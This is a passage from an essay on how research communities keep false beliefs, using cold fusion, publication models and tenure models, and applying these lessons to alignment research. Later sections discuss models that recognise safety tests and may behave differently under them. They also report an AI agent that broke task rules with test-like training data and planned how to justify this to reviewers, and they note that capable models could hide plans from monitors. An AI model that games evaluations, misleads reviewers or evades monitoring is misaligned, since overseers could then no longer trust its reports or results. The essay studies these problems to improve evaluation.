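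Cold fusion's scattered network also has explanations that don't depend on whether the effect exists. The network included everyone who had ever published on the subject, and about 59 percent of the papers in Ackermann's count came out in the first three years. Many authors presumably tried the experiment once and left before forming links. The believers who stayed might have been closely connected to one another. Bettencourt and Kaiser also suggested that young researchers connect a field as they move between laboratories. Few would build a career on cold fusion once it had become disreputable, so the reputation trap could partly explain the missing giant component.

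A much larger sample shows that ordinary research often lacks the supposed mark of success, a dense giant component. Citron and Way (2018), in *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, used software to sort 189,000 condensed-matter physics preprints into 50 topics by the words in their titles and abstracts. Only 22 of the topics changed fully from scattered groups to a dense giant component. Research on the mechanical properties of materials never formed one, but nobody regards it as pathological. Some of the software's topics may not be real communities, but hand-built samples also depend on which papers are chosen. Bettencourt and Kaiser counted 30,521 papers on carbon nanotubes up to 2005 in their 2008 report, but only 13,500 up to 2011 in their 2015 paper.

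### Claims that depend on a few authors

The most useful evidence concerns individual claims rather than whole fields. In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) collected 51,292 published claims that a particular drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular human gene. They checked these against a large set of automated experiments, whose results did not depend on any research group's expectations. A claim counted as replicated if the experiments showed a change in the same direction. Of the published claims, 56 percent replicated, compared with about 50 percent expected from random matching.

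The analysis of collaboration covered 2,493 claims that had support from several papers and gave consistent results in the automated experiments. A claim's community counted as centralised if a few people had written most of the papers about it. The odds of replication in the most centralised community were 0.36 times those in the least centralised, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.27 to 0.48. A claim with a 75 percent chance of replicating in the least centralised community would have about a 52 percent chance in the most centralised one.

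Claims with many supporting papers had a predicted probability of replication about 45 percent higher, in relative terms, when the community that produced the papers was decentralised. When a centralised community had produced all the support, a claim with many papers was about as likely to replicate as a claim with one. Papers that shared an author agreed with each other 99 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for papers by separate teams.

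This is compatible with the idea that successful fields become densely connected, because the two studies measured different things. A chain of collaborations can link hundreds of independent teams without any one person writing most of the papers on a claim. In the ten-researcher example, the two new papers connected eight people, but no one dominated the subject.

Danchev and colleagues suggest that close-knit groups may discourage outsiders from testing a claim or reporting what they find. Causation could also run the other way. If an effect isn't real, outsiders who try to reproduce it will mostly find nothing and publish nothing, so the original group will have written most of the papers. Centralisation would then be a result of the claim being false, but it could still be a useful warning.

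It can be an early warning sign when the first paper to confirm a claim shares an author with the original. In a subset of 295 well-supported claims, those first confirmed this way ended up with much more centralised communities. A funder could respond by paying an unconnected team to repeat the work. But the study does not show how often whole fields fail, and a claim that did not match the automated experiments may still be true under other conditions.

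### What a warning is worth

Even a fairly accurate indicator would be a poor basis for cutting funds if dead ends are uncommon. Suppose that 5 percent of fields are dead ends, and that an indicator flags 80 percent of those and 20 percent of the rest. Among 1,000 fields:

dead ends flagged = 50 × 0.8 = 40

other fields flagged = 950 × 0.2 = 190

share of flagged fields that are dead ends = 40 ÷ (40 + 190) ≈ 17 percent

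A funder deciding whether to cut every flagged field faces Feyerabend's dilemma. Doing so would end 190 sound fields along with 40 dead ends, and the funder would still be paying for the other 10 dead ends. This would make sense only if supporting a dead end did nearly five times as much harm as ending a sound field.

The same indicator would be quite useful for choosing which fields to examine more closely. The 230 flagged fields include 80 percent of the dead ends, so a funder could pay for independent replications or negative controls in those and leave the other 770 alone. A flagged field is also more likely to be a dead end if it belongs to a group that people already have reason to doubt. If 30 percent of the fields in such a group were dead ends, 63 percent of the flagged ones would be.

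The accuracy figures in this example are invented, and the real indicators may be less accurate. If a funder treated every field without a dense giant component as suspect, and most of Citron and Way's topics were sound, the false alarm rate would be over 50 percent. Even if the indicator still caught 80 percent of dead ends, a false alarm rate of 56 percent would mean that only about 7 percent of flagged fields were dead ends, which is hardly better than choosing fields at random.

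Nobody knows the detection rate either. Ackermann drew his indicators partly from descriptions of polywater and cold fusion and then tested them on the same two cases, so they were bound to fit fairly well. Even detecting two out of two new cases would be weak evidence, because an indicator that catches only 22 percent of dead ends would do that about one time in twenty. Polywater and cold fusion also collapsed spectacularly. Research on candidate genes for depression did not collapse that way, so an indicator that relied on a sudden fall would have missed it for years.

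A fair test would start with many young fields, including slow-growing ones, and calculate each indicator from their first few years of papers. A decade or two later, researchers who did not know the scores would judge which fields had become dead ends. None of these studies did that, so the accuracy of their indicators is unknown for fields that are still active, including alignment research.

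## Mathematical models: how a community can keep a false belief

Publication records show how fast a field grew or shrank, but not why its members kept believing something false. Some theorists study this by imagining a simple community of scientists, giving it rules for judging evidence or choosing successors, and working out what happens. Such a model can show that certain conditions are enough for an error to persist, but other conditions might have the same result, so it cannot show that those conditions held in any real field.

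### How much one negative result should count

Bayes's rule, the standard rule for changing a probability in the light of evidence, gives the effect of a negative result:

odds after = odds before × (chance of a negative result if the claim is true ÷ chance of a negative result if it is false)

Suppose someone is 90 percent sure of a claim, or gives it odds of 9 to 1. A strong test comes out negative 1 percent of the time if the claim is true and 99 percent of the time if it is false. A single negative result changes her odds to 9 × (0.01 ÷ 0.99), or 1 to 11, so she is now about 8 percent sure.

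With a weak test, the two figures might be 45 and 55 percent. One negative result then lowers her odds only to about 7.4 to 1, and she needs about 23 in a row to reach 1 to 11. But even if the claim is false, this test comes out positive 45 percent of the time, and each positive result cancels a negative one. On average, she would need about 230 tests to get 23 more negative results than positive ones.

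Tests this weak are common. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, collected 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study detects an effect that exists. For small effects in the social and behavioural sciences, average power was 24 percent and had not improved in six decades. With that power and the usual 5 percent threshold, a study finds no effect 76 percent of the time if the effect is real and 95 percent if it isn't. About 21 such null results would provide as much evidence against an effect as one null result from a strong test, and a single false positive would cancel about seven of them.

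Selective publication does more damage when tests are weak. If journals print every positive result from the 45/55 test but fewer than 82 percent of the negative ones, a reader who takes the papers at face value will grow more confident in a false claim as they accumulate. With the strong test, journals would have to reject about 99 percent of negative results to mislead her. Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, modelled how minor claims become accepted after one or two dozen studies. They point out that a false claim may still be rejected later, because it will start to conflict with other accepted facts. Cold fusion conflicted with nuclear physics from the start, but a link between one gene and depression conflicted with few accepted facts.

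People can also disagree about how strong a test is. A cold fusion proponent who thought that only one properly built cell in ten produced heat would expect a failure 90 percent of the time even if the effect was real. If he expected a failure 99 percent of the time when the effect was not real, one failure would lower his odds that it was real only from 9 to 1 to about 8 to 1. His critics thought the same failure was strong evidence against the effect, and both sides could be updating correctly from their own assumptions.

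### Akerlof and Michaillat: choosing like-minded successors

The economists Akerlof and Michaillat (2018), in *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*, modelled a field with two rival paradigms, the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's term for a shared framework of theory and method. One paradigm describes the world better than the other, but nobody knows which. The model has four main variables:

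- σ is the share of tenured scientists who hold the better paradigm.
- α is the probability that an unbiased evaluator denies tenure to a candidate from the better paradigm.
- β is the probability that an unbiased evaluator grants tenure to a candidate from the worse paradigm. Akerlof and Michaillat call 1 − β the field's power.
- ε is the strength of evaluators' bias towards their own side, from 0 to 1.

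In one model, tenured scientists train students, who adopt their teacher's paradigm and keep it for life. A randomly chosen tenured scientist then decides whether each student gets tenure. Candidates from the better paradigm do somewhat better research on average, so they have the advantage if evaluators are unbiased.

Bias changes how often evaluators make the two mistakes, rejecting a better candidate and accepting a worse one. An evaluator from the better paradigm makes both less often, by a factor of 1 − ε. An evaluator from the worse paradigm makes both more often, by a factor of 1 + ε. Averaged over all evaluators, the factor is 1 + ε(1 − 2σ), which is above 1 whenever the better paradigm is in the minority. The worse paradigm gains ground if its candidates are now more likely to get tenure, which happens when:

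(α + β) × [1 + ε(1 − 2σ)] > 1

In the model, a false paradigm survives if the evidence only slightly distinguishes good candidates from bad ones, evaluators favour their own side, and few evaluators start with the better view.

Take α = 0.4, β = 0.5 and ε = 0.2. Without bias, 60 percent of the better candidates and 50 percent of the worse ones would get tenure. If only 10 percent of tenured scientists hold the better paradigm, the factor is 1.16, and the figures become about 54 and 58 percent. The better paradigm shrinks, so the next candidate is even more likely to face a hostile evaluator. The tipping point is:

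σ* = ½ × [1 − (1 − α − β) ÷ (ε × (α + β))] ≈ 0.22

The better paradigm takes over if it starts with more than 22 percent of the tenured scientists, and dies out if it starts with less. This trap exists only when power is below α + ε ÷ (1 + ε), which is about 0.57 here. Without bias, the better paradigm always wins eventually, and weak evidence only slows it down, as the economist Milton Friedman had argued.

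Better evidence can free a trapped field. In this example, with the better paradigm still at 10 percent, raising the field's power from 0.50 to 0.54 is enough to reverse the trend. Each new supporter then makes the next evaluation slightly fairer, so the recovery speeds up.

Nobody in the model changes their mind, so the community's beliefs shift only when one generation replaces another. This turnover can entrench an error, because the people who retire have chosen their replacements. Planck's remark about opponents dying out doesn't account for this possibility. Real scientists do change their minds, as most geologists did about continental drift, so the model probably overstates how easily large, open fields get stuck on a false belief. It fits an insulated community better, since its members review one another's work.

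Akerlof and Michaillat found that the trap remains when a committee decides on tenure, and even when scientists with the better paradigm train more students. They describe four historical cases. In one, astronomers had no powerful test of whether the Earth moves until Galileo's telescopes. In another, surgeons had evidence but did not use it to choose their successors. Figures published in 1961 indicated that radical mastectomy, a debilitating operation for breast cancer, saved no more lives than less extensive surgery. Radical mastectomy still made up 86 percent of breast cancer operations in 1968, and trainees became surgeons by performing it well. A randomised trial confirmed the 1961 finding in 1981. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, because Akerlof and Michaillat chose them to fit and did not estimate the model's variables for any case.

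### Smaldino and McElreath: selection for publishable methods

Bias towards one's own side isn't necessary for a field to go wrong. In the model that Smaldino and McElreath built, 100 honest laboratories compete only on publications. One in ten of the new hypotheses they test is true, and they can publish a new finding only if it is positive. Each laboratory detects a true effect 80 percent of the time. Laboratories differ in effort, which prevents false positives but takes time:

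false-positive rate = power ÷ [1 + (1 − power) × effort]

The model's own values for a high-effort and a low-effort laboratory give these results:

| | Effort 75 | Effort 15 |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 5% | 20% |
| Studies per 100 time steps | 62.5 | 76.5 |
| Publishable new findings | 7.8 | 19.9 |
| Share of those findings that are false | 36% | 69% |

The careless laboratory publishes about two and a half times as much as the careful one. At each step of the model, an old laboratory closes and a new one copies the methods of a successful laboratory, with small random changes. Effort therefore falls over time, although nobody cheats or notices the incentive.

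Smaldino and McElreath then tested whether replication could stop this decline. They deliberately chose conditions that strongly favoured replication. A laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained by publishing. Effort still eventually fell to its minimum, even when half of all studies were replications. Some careless laboratories always avoid detection, and the luckiest of them have the best records, so other laboratories imitate them most.

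In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the model from its written description and found a coding error. In the original program, laboratories ignored their inherited tendency to replicate. With the error fixed, replications grew to make up nearly all research before declining, but they were low-effort, so quality still fell. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) published a correction and kept their conclusion.

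The model assumes that success depends only on the number of publications and that negative results on new hypotheses are never published. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that careers also depend on the quality and importance of the work. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) notes that more journals now publish negative results, and that some accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the outcome. The pressure towards carelessness may therefore be weaker in practice than in the original model.

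The model is also better at explaining why a field keeps producing false findings than why it holds on to a particular one. Research on candidate genes for depression fits the model well. Its small studies were cheap and often gave publishable results, so the method could outlast any single claim about a gene.

### Zollman: when slower communication helps

*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) models how a group of scientists can settle on an answer too soon. Each scientist chooses between two methods without knowing which works more often, like a gambler facing two slot machines. In every round, the scientists use the method they think is better, then update their beliefs from their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from. If early bad luck makes everyone drop the better method, nobody collects more evidence about it, and the mistake can become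 permanent.

In a later version, the better method succeeded 50 percent of the time and the worse one 49.9 percent. Zollman compared a ring, in which each scientist hears from two neighbours, with a group in which everyone hears from everyone. The ring settled on the better method more often. A misleading result reached only two other people at first, so the rest kept trying both methods. However, the ring took longer to agree.

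Zollman's real-world example is stomach ulcers. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and reported that no bacteria lived in the stomach. He had used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. Most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, and few took it seriously again until the late 1970s. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later won a Nobel Prize for showing that the idea was right. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with success, but he could not get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him.

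Separation from the mainstream kept a good idea alive in Lykoudis's practice, but it can also keep a bad one alive. Most doctors in 1960 would have seen him much as physicists now see a cold fusion researcher with a home laboratory. Zollman found that stubbornness protects a minority idea in the same way as slow communication, and that either can help a group. But when the scientists in his model were both stubborn and poorly connected, they often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds. *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022), which lets the connections change over time, found that scientists who had rejected the better option tended to end up in small groups on the edge of the network, agreeing with one another.

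*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) reports that the advantage Zollman found in having fewer connections is not robust when the model's numbers change. One of those numbers is the gap between the methods' success rates. With rates of 50 and 49.9 percent, the worse method will look better about 48 percent of the time, even after 1,000 attempts with each. With rates of 60 and 50 percent, this would happen less than once in 100,000 comparisons, so slower communication would prevent almost no errors. Researchers rarely know in advance how large the gap is.

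Other models support parts of the idea. In *The Impact of Connectivity on the Production and Diffusion of Knowledge* (2022), people with more connections experiment less because they can wait for others to experiment. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) adds a desire to conform to colleagues, and finds that this generally makes people less likely to choose the better option. Some act against their own beliefs to match the group, so a count of papers would not show how many had privately changed their minds.

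Cutting scientists off from each other's results would be a strange policy. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that ways of preserving a variety of approaches can also delay agreement on a theory that works. They discuss having funding bodies coordinate who studies what. A funder could then pay a few scientists to continue with an unpopular method while everyone still reads each other's results, and stop paying once the evidence was strong.

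### What one would have to measure

To apply these models to a real field, someone would have to replace the invented numbers with measurements.

| Quantity | Where it matters | A possible measurement |
|---|---|---|
| How often a test fails if the claim is true, and if it is false | Bayes's rule | Run it on cases with known answers, including negative controls |
| Share of senior people on each side | Akerlof and Michaillat | Anonymous survey |
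| Bias towards one's own side | Akerlof and Michaillat | Send the same applications to reviewers from both sides |
| Effect of good evidence on hiring and grants | Akerlof and Michaillat | Compare past decisions with later replications |
| Extra papers gained by cutting corners | Smaldino and McElreath | Compare the output of groups with strict and loose methods |
| Share of negative results that reach print | Smaldino and McElreath | Compare registered studies with published ones |
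| Who learns of whose results, and how soon | Zollman | Citations, joint papers and shared meetings |
| Difference in success between rival methods | Zollman | Try both on the same problems |

The calculation with 23 negative results also treats each one as independent evidence, which they may not be. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) reports that centralised communities studying the effects of drugs on genes tended to rely on the same earlier papers and methods. If 23 experiments share a faulty method, they may provide little more evidence than one.

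α and β are the hardest quantities to measure because they depend on which side is right. Settled disputes can supply estimates, but the fields that settled them may have had better tests than fields where the dispute continues. Bias and the fate of negative results are easier to measure, even during a dispute, and funders can do something about both.

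## Tests available in alignment research, and their limits

Cold fusion researchers could blame a failed replication on bad palladium. Alignment researchers can rule out that kind of explanation by testing exact copies of the same model. But they make three kinds of claim, and experiments on today's models can settle only one.

### Three kinds of claim

Claims about existing models are the easiest to test. A researcher might say that a training method makes a chatbot flatter its users less, or that part of its network stores the locations of cities. To test the first claim, others can apply the method to a copy of the model and compare it with the original on questions that the method's inventor never saw. To test the second, they can repeat the analysis on a network that has never learned any geography. The first claim fails for that model if the training makes no difference, and the second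 fails if the analysis finds cities just as well in the network that learned no geography.

Researchers also claim that a method will keep working on far more capable models. Results on present models cannot settle this, because the conditions that would make the method fail may not exist yet. Suppose people keep a model honest by checking its answers and rewarding the good ones. This can work while they can tell which answers are good. Once the model's work is too difficult for them to check, they may reward answers that are merely convincing. Experiments that use answers they can check will not include that situation.

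Passing today's tests is weak evidence that an alignment method will keep working on more capable models. If 90 percent of the methods that will keep working pass, and so do 80 percent of those that won't, then by Bayes's rule a pass raises by only an eighth the odds that a method will keep working. A failure isn't conclusive either, since a method may need abilities that present models lack. Researchers can partly test whether a method will keep working by predicting, before the next model exists, how the method will do on it. But a method could pass several such tests and still fail after a larger jump in capability.

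Finally, some researchers claim that a theoretical result bears on real systems. A proof establishes that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions, but not that any real system satisfies them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on methods for explaining how neural networks work internally, gives the example of a small network whose input is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Someone who switches off one unit at a time sees no change in the output, so they cannot tell whether the network works through A, through B or through both.

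The paper proves that forcing each unit to a chosen value settles the question. Forcing A to 1 makes the network output 1 even when the input is 0, which would not happen if only B mattered. The proof is correct, but in a large network the backup routes may operate only in some contexts, and the paper acknowledges that finding the right interventions in such networks is an open problem. Bauer made a similar point in answering Feynman's energy argument against polywater.

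### No independent record of what a model represents

Chemists ended the polywater dispute by identifying what was in the tubes. Alignment researchers can read every number inside an open model, but they can't check an explanation against an independent record of what the numbers represent or what the model "wants", because they don't have one. *Dead Salmons* cites exhaustive studies of toy networks that found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour.

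One way around this is to train a model to have a known habit, then test methods on it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to add type hints, which are optional labels in computer code, during tests but not in ordinary use. The researchers could then check that adjusting the model's internal activity towards ordinary use reduced the habit. This resembles sending a known electrostatic pulse into Weber's gravitational-wave detector, and Collins's objection applies here too, because a planted habit may not resemble one that a model picks up in normal training.

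Researchers can run a negative control without knowing the right answer. The 2025 paper takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to reflect the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The equivalent in AI is to apply a method to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

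The paper did this with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity to detect one labelled property. For each of three properties, it compared probes on a trained network with probes on 100 randomised versions. The chance of a false alarm is:

p = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random networks)

A trained network that beats all 100 gets p = 1/101, or about 1 percent.

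| Property | Network | Result against random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT, an early language model | No layer was distinguishable |
| A word's part of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers did better |
| A place's latitude and longitude | Pythia-160M, a small language model | The last layers did better |

For the film reviews, every layer of the trained network scored well above guessing, so a researcher who used guessing as the baseline would have reported a discovery. Random networks do well because the words themselves carry much of the information, and some of it remains after the network scrambles it. In the geography test, a probe explained about 45 percent of the variation in location from the model's initial representation of the words, before any layer had processed them.

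The control is more useful because it didn't reject every result. In the geography test, the last layers still showed a real gain. A probe that fails the control gives no good evidence that training put the information in the network, though the information may still be there. Even when a probe passes, the network may not use what the probe finds. Other methods need the same control, including sparse autoencoders, which have found apparently readable concepts in random networks.

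### Proxy tasks and what they measure

Alignment researchers often study situations that do not exist yet by using proxy tasks they can measure on current models. One example is scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully judge. Researchers have studied it with GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and QuALITY, which asks about long passages of text. Both have answer keys, so researchers can measure success, but the future problem is hard because nobody will have correct answers to check against.

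In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether safety benchmarks measured anything beyond general ability. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and medicine, into one capability score that captured about 71 percent of the variation. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed.

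| Benchmark | Meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Scalable oversight | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Moral knowledge | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| GPQA | Scalable oversight | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Fairness in decisions | 0.33 |
| TAP | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safety training | −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's view | −0.67 |

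Several of the safety benchmarks correlated more strongly with capability than the general benchmarks did with one another, which was about 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely measured capability. A company could improve its score on those by training a bigger model and then present the result as progress on safety.

A benchmark that correlates highly with capabilities can still be useful. More capable models may in fact repeat fewer misconceptions, in which case researchers have less reason to work on that problem. The correlation is also calculated across different models, so it is weak evidence of how a method affects a single model. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, which combines accuracy with how well a model judges its own uncertainty. It may be a fair way to compare two techniques on the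 same model, but across different models it mostly tracks accuracy.

Ren was later the lead author of MASK, a 2025 benchmark designed to separate honesty from accuracy. It tests whether a model under pressure will say something false when it apparently has the correct information, so more factual knowledge is not enough for a good score.

### Models that recognise a test

Wood's test of N-rays worked because the observers could not tell when he had removed the prism, but a language model can often tell when it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a project with the British government's AI Security Institute, asked 12 models to sort transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. A model's score was how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89.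 Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. Needham and colleagues reported scores of up to 0.83 in 2025, but they used different transcripts, so the two studies do not establish a trend.

Some models also say, without being asked, that they suspect they are being tested. The AI company Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 20 percent of cases early in training and in 80 percent later. In 2026 Anthropic described the rate for Claude Sonnet 5 as significantly higher than in earlier models. But *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found rates below 5 percent in every condition for 11 of 15 models. These figures count only written suspicions, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

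The most important question is whether models behave differently when they suspect a test, and the evidence conflicts. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed internal signals in Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic reporting modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour for that model, mainly cooperation with misuse. Anthropic added that suspecting a test might be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case the tests would not overstate its safety. Bharadwaj summarises work by the company Goodfire and the AI Security Institute which found that models' stated awareness of tests inflates measured safety.

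*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) shows that researchers can at least vary models' awareness of being tested. In the model QwQ, they lowered the rate of awareness on a set of harmful requests from 22.9 percent to zero, or raised it to 54.7 percent. The resulting changes in behaviour differed in size and even direction from model to model. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) offers a partial explanation, finding that a model's ability to detect a test is only weakly related to whether it acts on that knowledge.

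The effect on behaviour is therefore probably real in some models and small in others. That still makes a good result on a safety test weaker evidence that a model is safe, because the model may have recognised the test. *A Calibrated Instrument* reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to have recognised the evaluation.

### Methods and models that change before a dispute ends

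The conflicting studies mostly used different models, and newer models will probably replace those before anyone reconciles the results. The test questions also become outdated. Needham and colleagues chose five questions that worked well on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, and used them on every model. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set like this could understate another model's ability by up to 0.08. One question they selected for five of six models was no better than guessing on GPT-5.4.

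If someone repeats the 2025 test on a new model and gets a lower score, the new model may be worse at recognising tests, or the old questions may not suit it. This is a version of the experimenter's regress. Li and colleagues partly avoided it by choosing questions separately for each model on one set of transcripts, then checking them on transcripts they had held back. They could score the answers because they knew which transcripts came from tests, but they still had to assume that the models answered honestly.

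Benchmarks can also stop measuring what they once did. Ren and colleagues thought two older tests of robustness, ANLI for language and ImageNet-A for images, might have measured something distinct from general performance in earlier models. By 2024 the scores mostly followed general performance, so a researcher who relied on an old validation of either test would have been misled.

Researchers can avoid some of this by testing disputed claims on open models, since anyone can store the files and run the same experiment years later. But people may lose interest in a model once it falls out of use. A claim can then disappear from the literature without anyone having refuted it, and return later in a slightly different form.

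### What automated researchers can do

Alignment research can now produce clear results quickly when a problem is well defined. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a 2026 study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set AI agents to work on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and revealing private information. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on small open models, training for about 30 minutes per attempt.

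The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. The score on each was:

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if performance on any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent could not succeed by mastering just one.

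They also hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents. For all ten failures, models trained with the agents' best method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Another AI system wrote new conversations to provoke each failure, and the trained models did better in almost every comparison. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

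For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. If all 150 had been equally good, random error alone would have put the highest score about 2.6 standard errors above its true value.

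The check for side effects was also weak. Scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each method passed because its own drop was within the margin of error. But if the methods had no real effect on IFEval and the ten tests were independent, the chance of all ten scores falling would be about one in 1,000. The true chance is somewhat higher because all ten tests used the same 200 prompts. The methods probably reduced the models' ability to follow instructions somewhat.

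Even so, this is good evidence for claims about present models, but much weaker evidence for claims about far more capable ones. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 prepare training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. The early version scored 65 percent on alignment, compared with 72 percent for the released version. But the two models were only two points apart on a general capability index, at 156 and 158, and a person can still follow what both of them do.

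The agents also depended on people to identify each failure and build a way to measure it first. They would have no measure to optimise if nobody had noticed a failure, or if it appeared only after days of independent work. Scalable oversight would be a harder problem for them, because a method's mistakes could also mislead whoever scores it. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to such research.

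### Learning from real use

Some researchers think these limits matter less than they seem, because people now use AI systems widely and can learn from what goes wrong. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his job in AI safety because he saw no point in more speculative work. He argues that alignment is easier than expected because "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". In his view, progress has been smooth and no single new model will gain a decisive advantage. Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, agrees that developers can improve their safeguards step by step. If they are right, developers can break a claim about far more capable models into smaller claims and test each one when the next model arrives.

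An incident from Chen and colleagues' 2026 study supports part of this argument. One of the agents working on sycophancy wanted to use training data that closely imitated the test, which the rules prohibited. It wrote in its private reasoning that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern" if it varied the wording enough. Although this was an experiment, the agent was doing real research, and the researchers had designed the task to resist cheating rather than provoke it. A monitor that read the agents' reasoning found 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods. Eight of these cases involved attempts to mislead the reviewer, and none of those eight produced a method that reached the top three. Chen and colleagues learned about a real failure with little harm done, much as Garriga-Alonso would expect.

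But the agent had written its plan down where the monitor could read it, and Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The 39 cases are only those the monitor caught. A more capable model that hid its plans well would look as clean on the record as an honest one. Leike says that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because present models aren't really superhuman, and Ryan Greenblatt of the research organisation Redwood Research expects many methods to fail once models are superhuman.

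Real use is therefore a good test for failures that leave evidence and do limited damage. A developer could make the test more informative by secretly adding known examples of cheating and counting how many the monitor finds. If it found only 60 of 100, the developer would know that a clean record could include cheating the monitor had missed. Finding all 100 would be harder to interpret, because people can only plant the kinds of cheating they have thought of.

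## Alignment research lines cut after negative results

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in March 2025 that it would put less effort into sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which it had spent much of 2024 developing. Interpretability research tries to explain how neural networks work internally, and SAEs were one of its most popular methods. The decision is unusually easy to examine because the team published the disappointing experiment and its reasons for moving on, and other researchers publicly disputed both.

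### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model turns each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, called activations, and changes them layer by layer. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. A single number often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to interpret. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model gives each concept its own direction, meaning a pattern across all the numbers, so it can represent more concepts than it has numbers. This can work as long as only a few concepts are present at once.

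An SAE is a small network that tries to recover those directions. Its first part, the encoder, turns the activations x into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero. Its second part, the decoder, rebuilds an approximate copy of x by adding up directions:

copy of x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + a constant

Each direction d is an item in the SAE's dictionary, and each z gives the strength of that item in the text at hand. Dictionaries are often 32 times as long as the list of activations, which makes 73,728 items for Gemma 2 2B. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard quantity that training tries to minimise:

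loss = average of [(squared difference between x and its copy) + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)]

The first term penalises a poor copy, and the second penalises using many items or using them strongly. λ sets the balance between them. Without the second term, the SAE could make an excellent copy from a meaningless blend of thousands of items. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the SAE could use one more item with a strength of 2. Using it would add 0.2 to the second term, so the total loss would fall only if the squared difference fell by more than 0.2. An SAE may therefore leave out a faint concept even if the model uses it. Some newer designs drop the penalty and limit the number of active items instead.

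Nobody tells an SAE which concepts to look for. Researchers name the items afterwards by reading the texts in which each is active, or by asking a language model to do so. A linear probe works the other way round. Someone first collects examples with and without a property, such as harmful and harmless requests, and training then finds the weights w and the constant b that best separate them:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

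A probe is cheap and simple, but it can detect only a property that someone has thought to label.

### A dictionary with nothing to check it against

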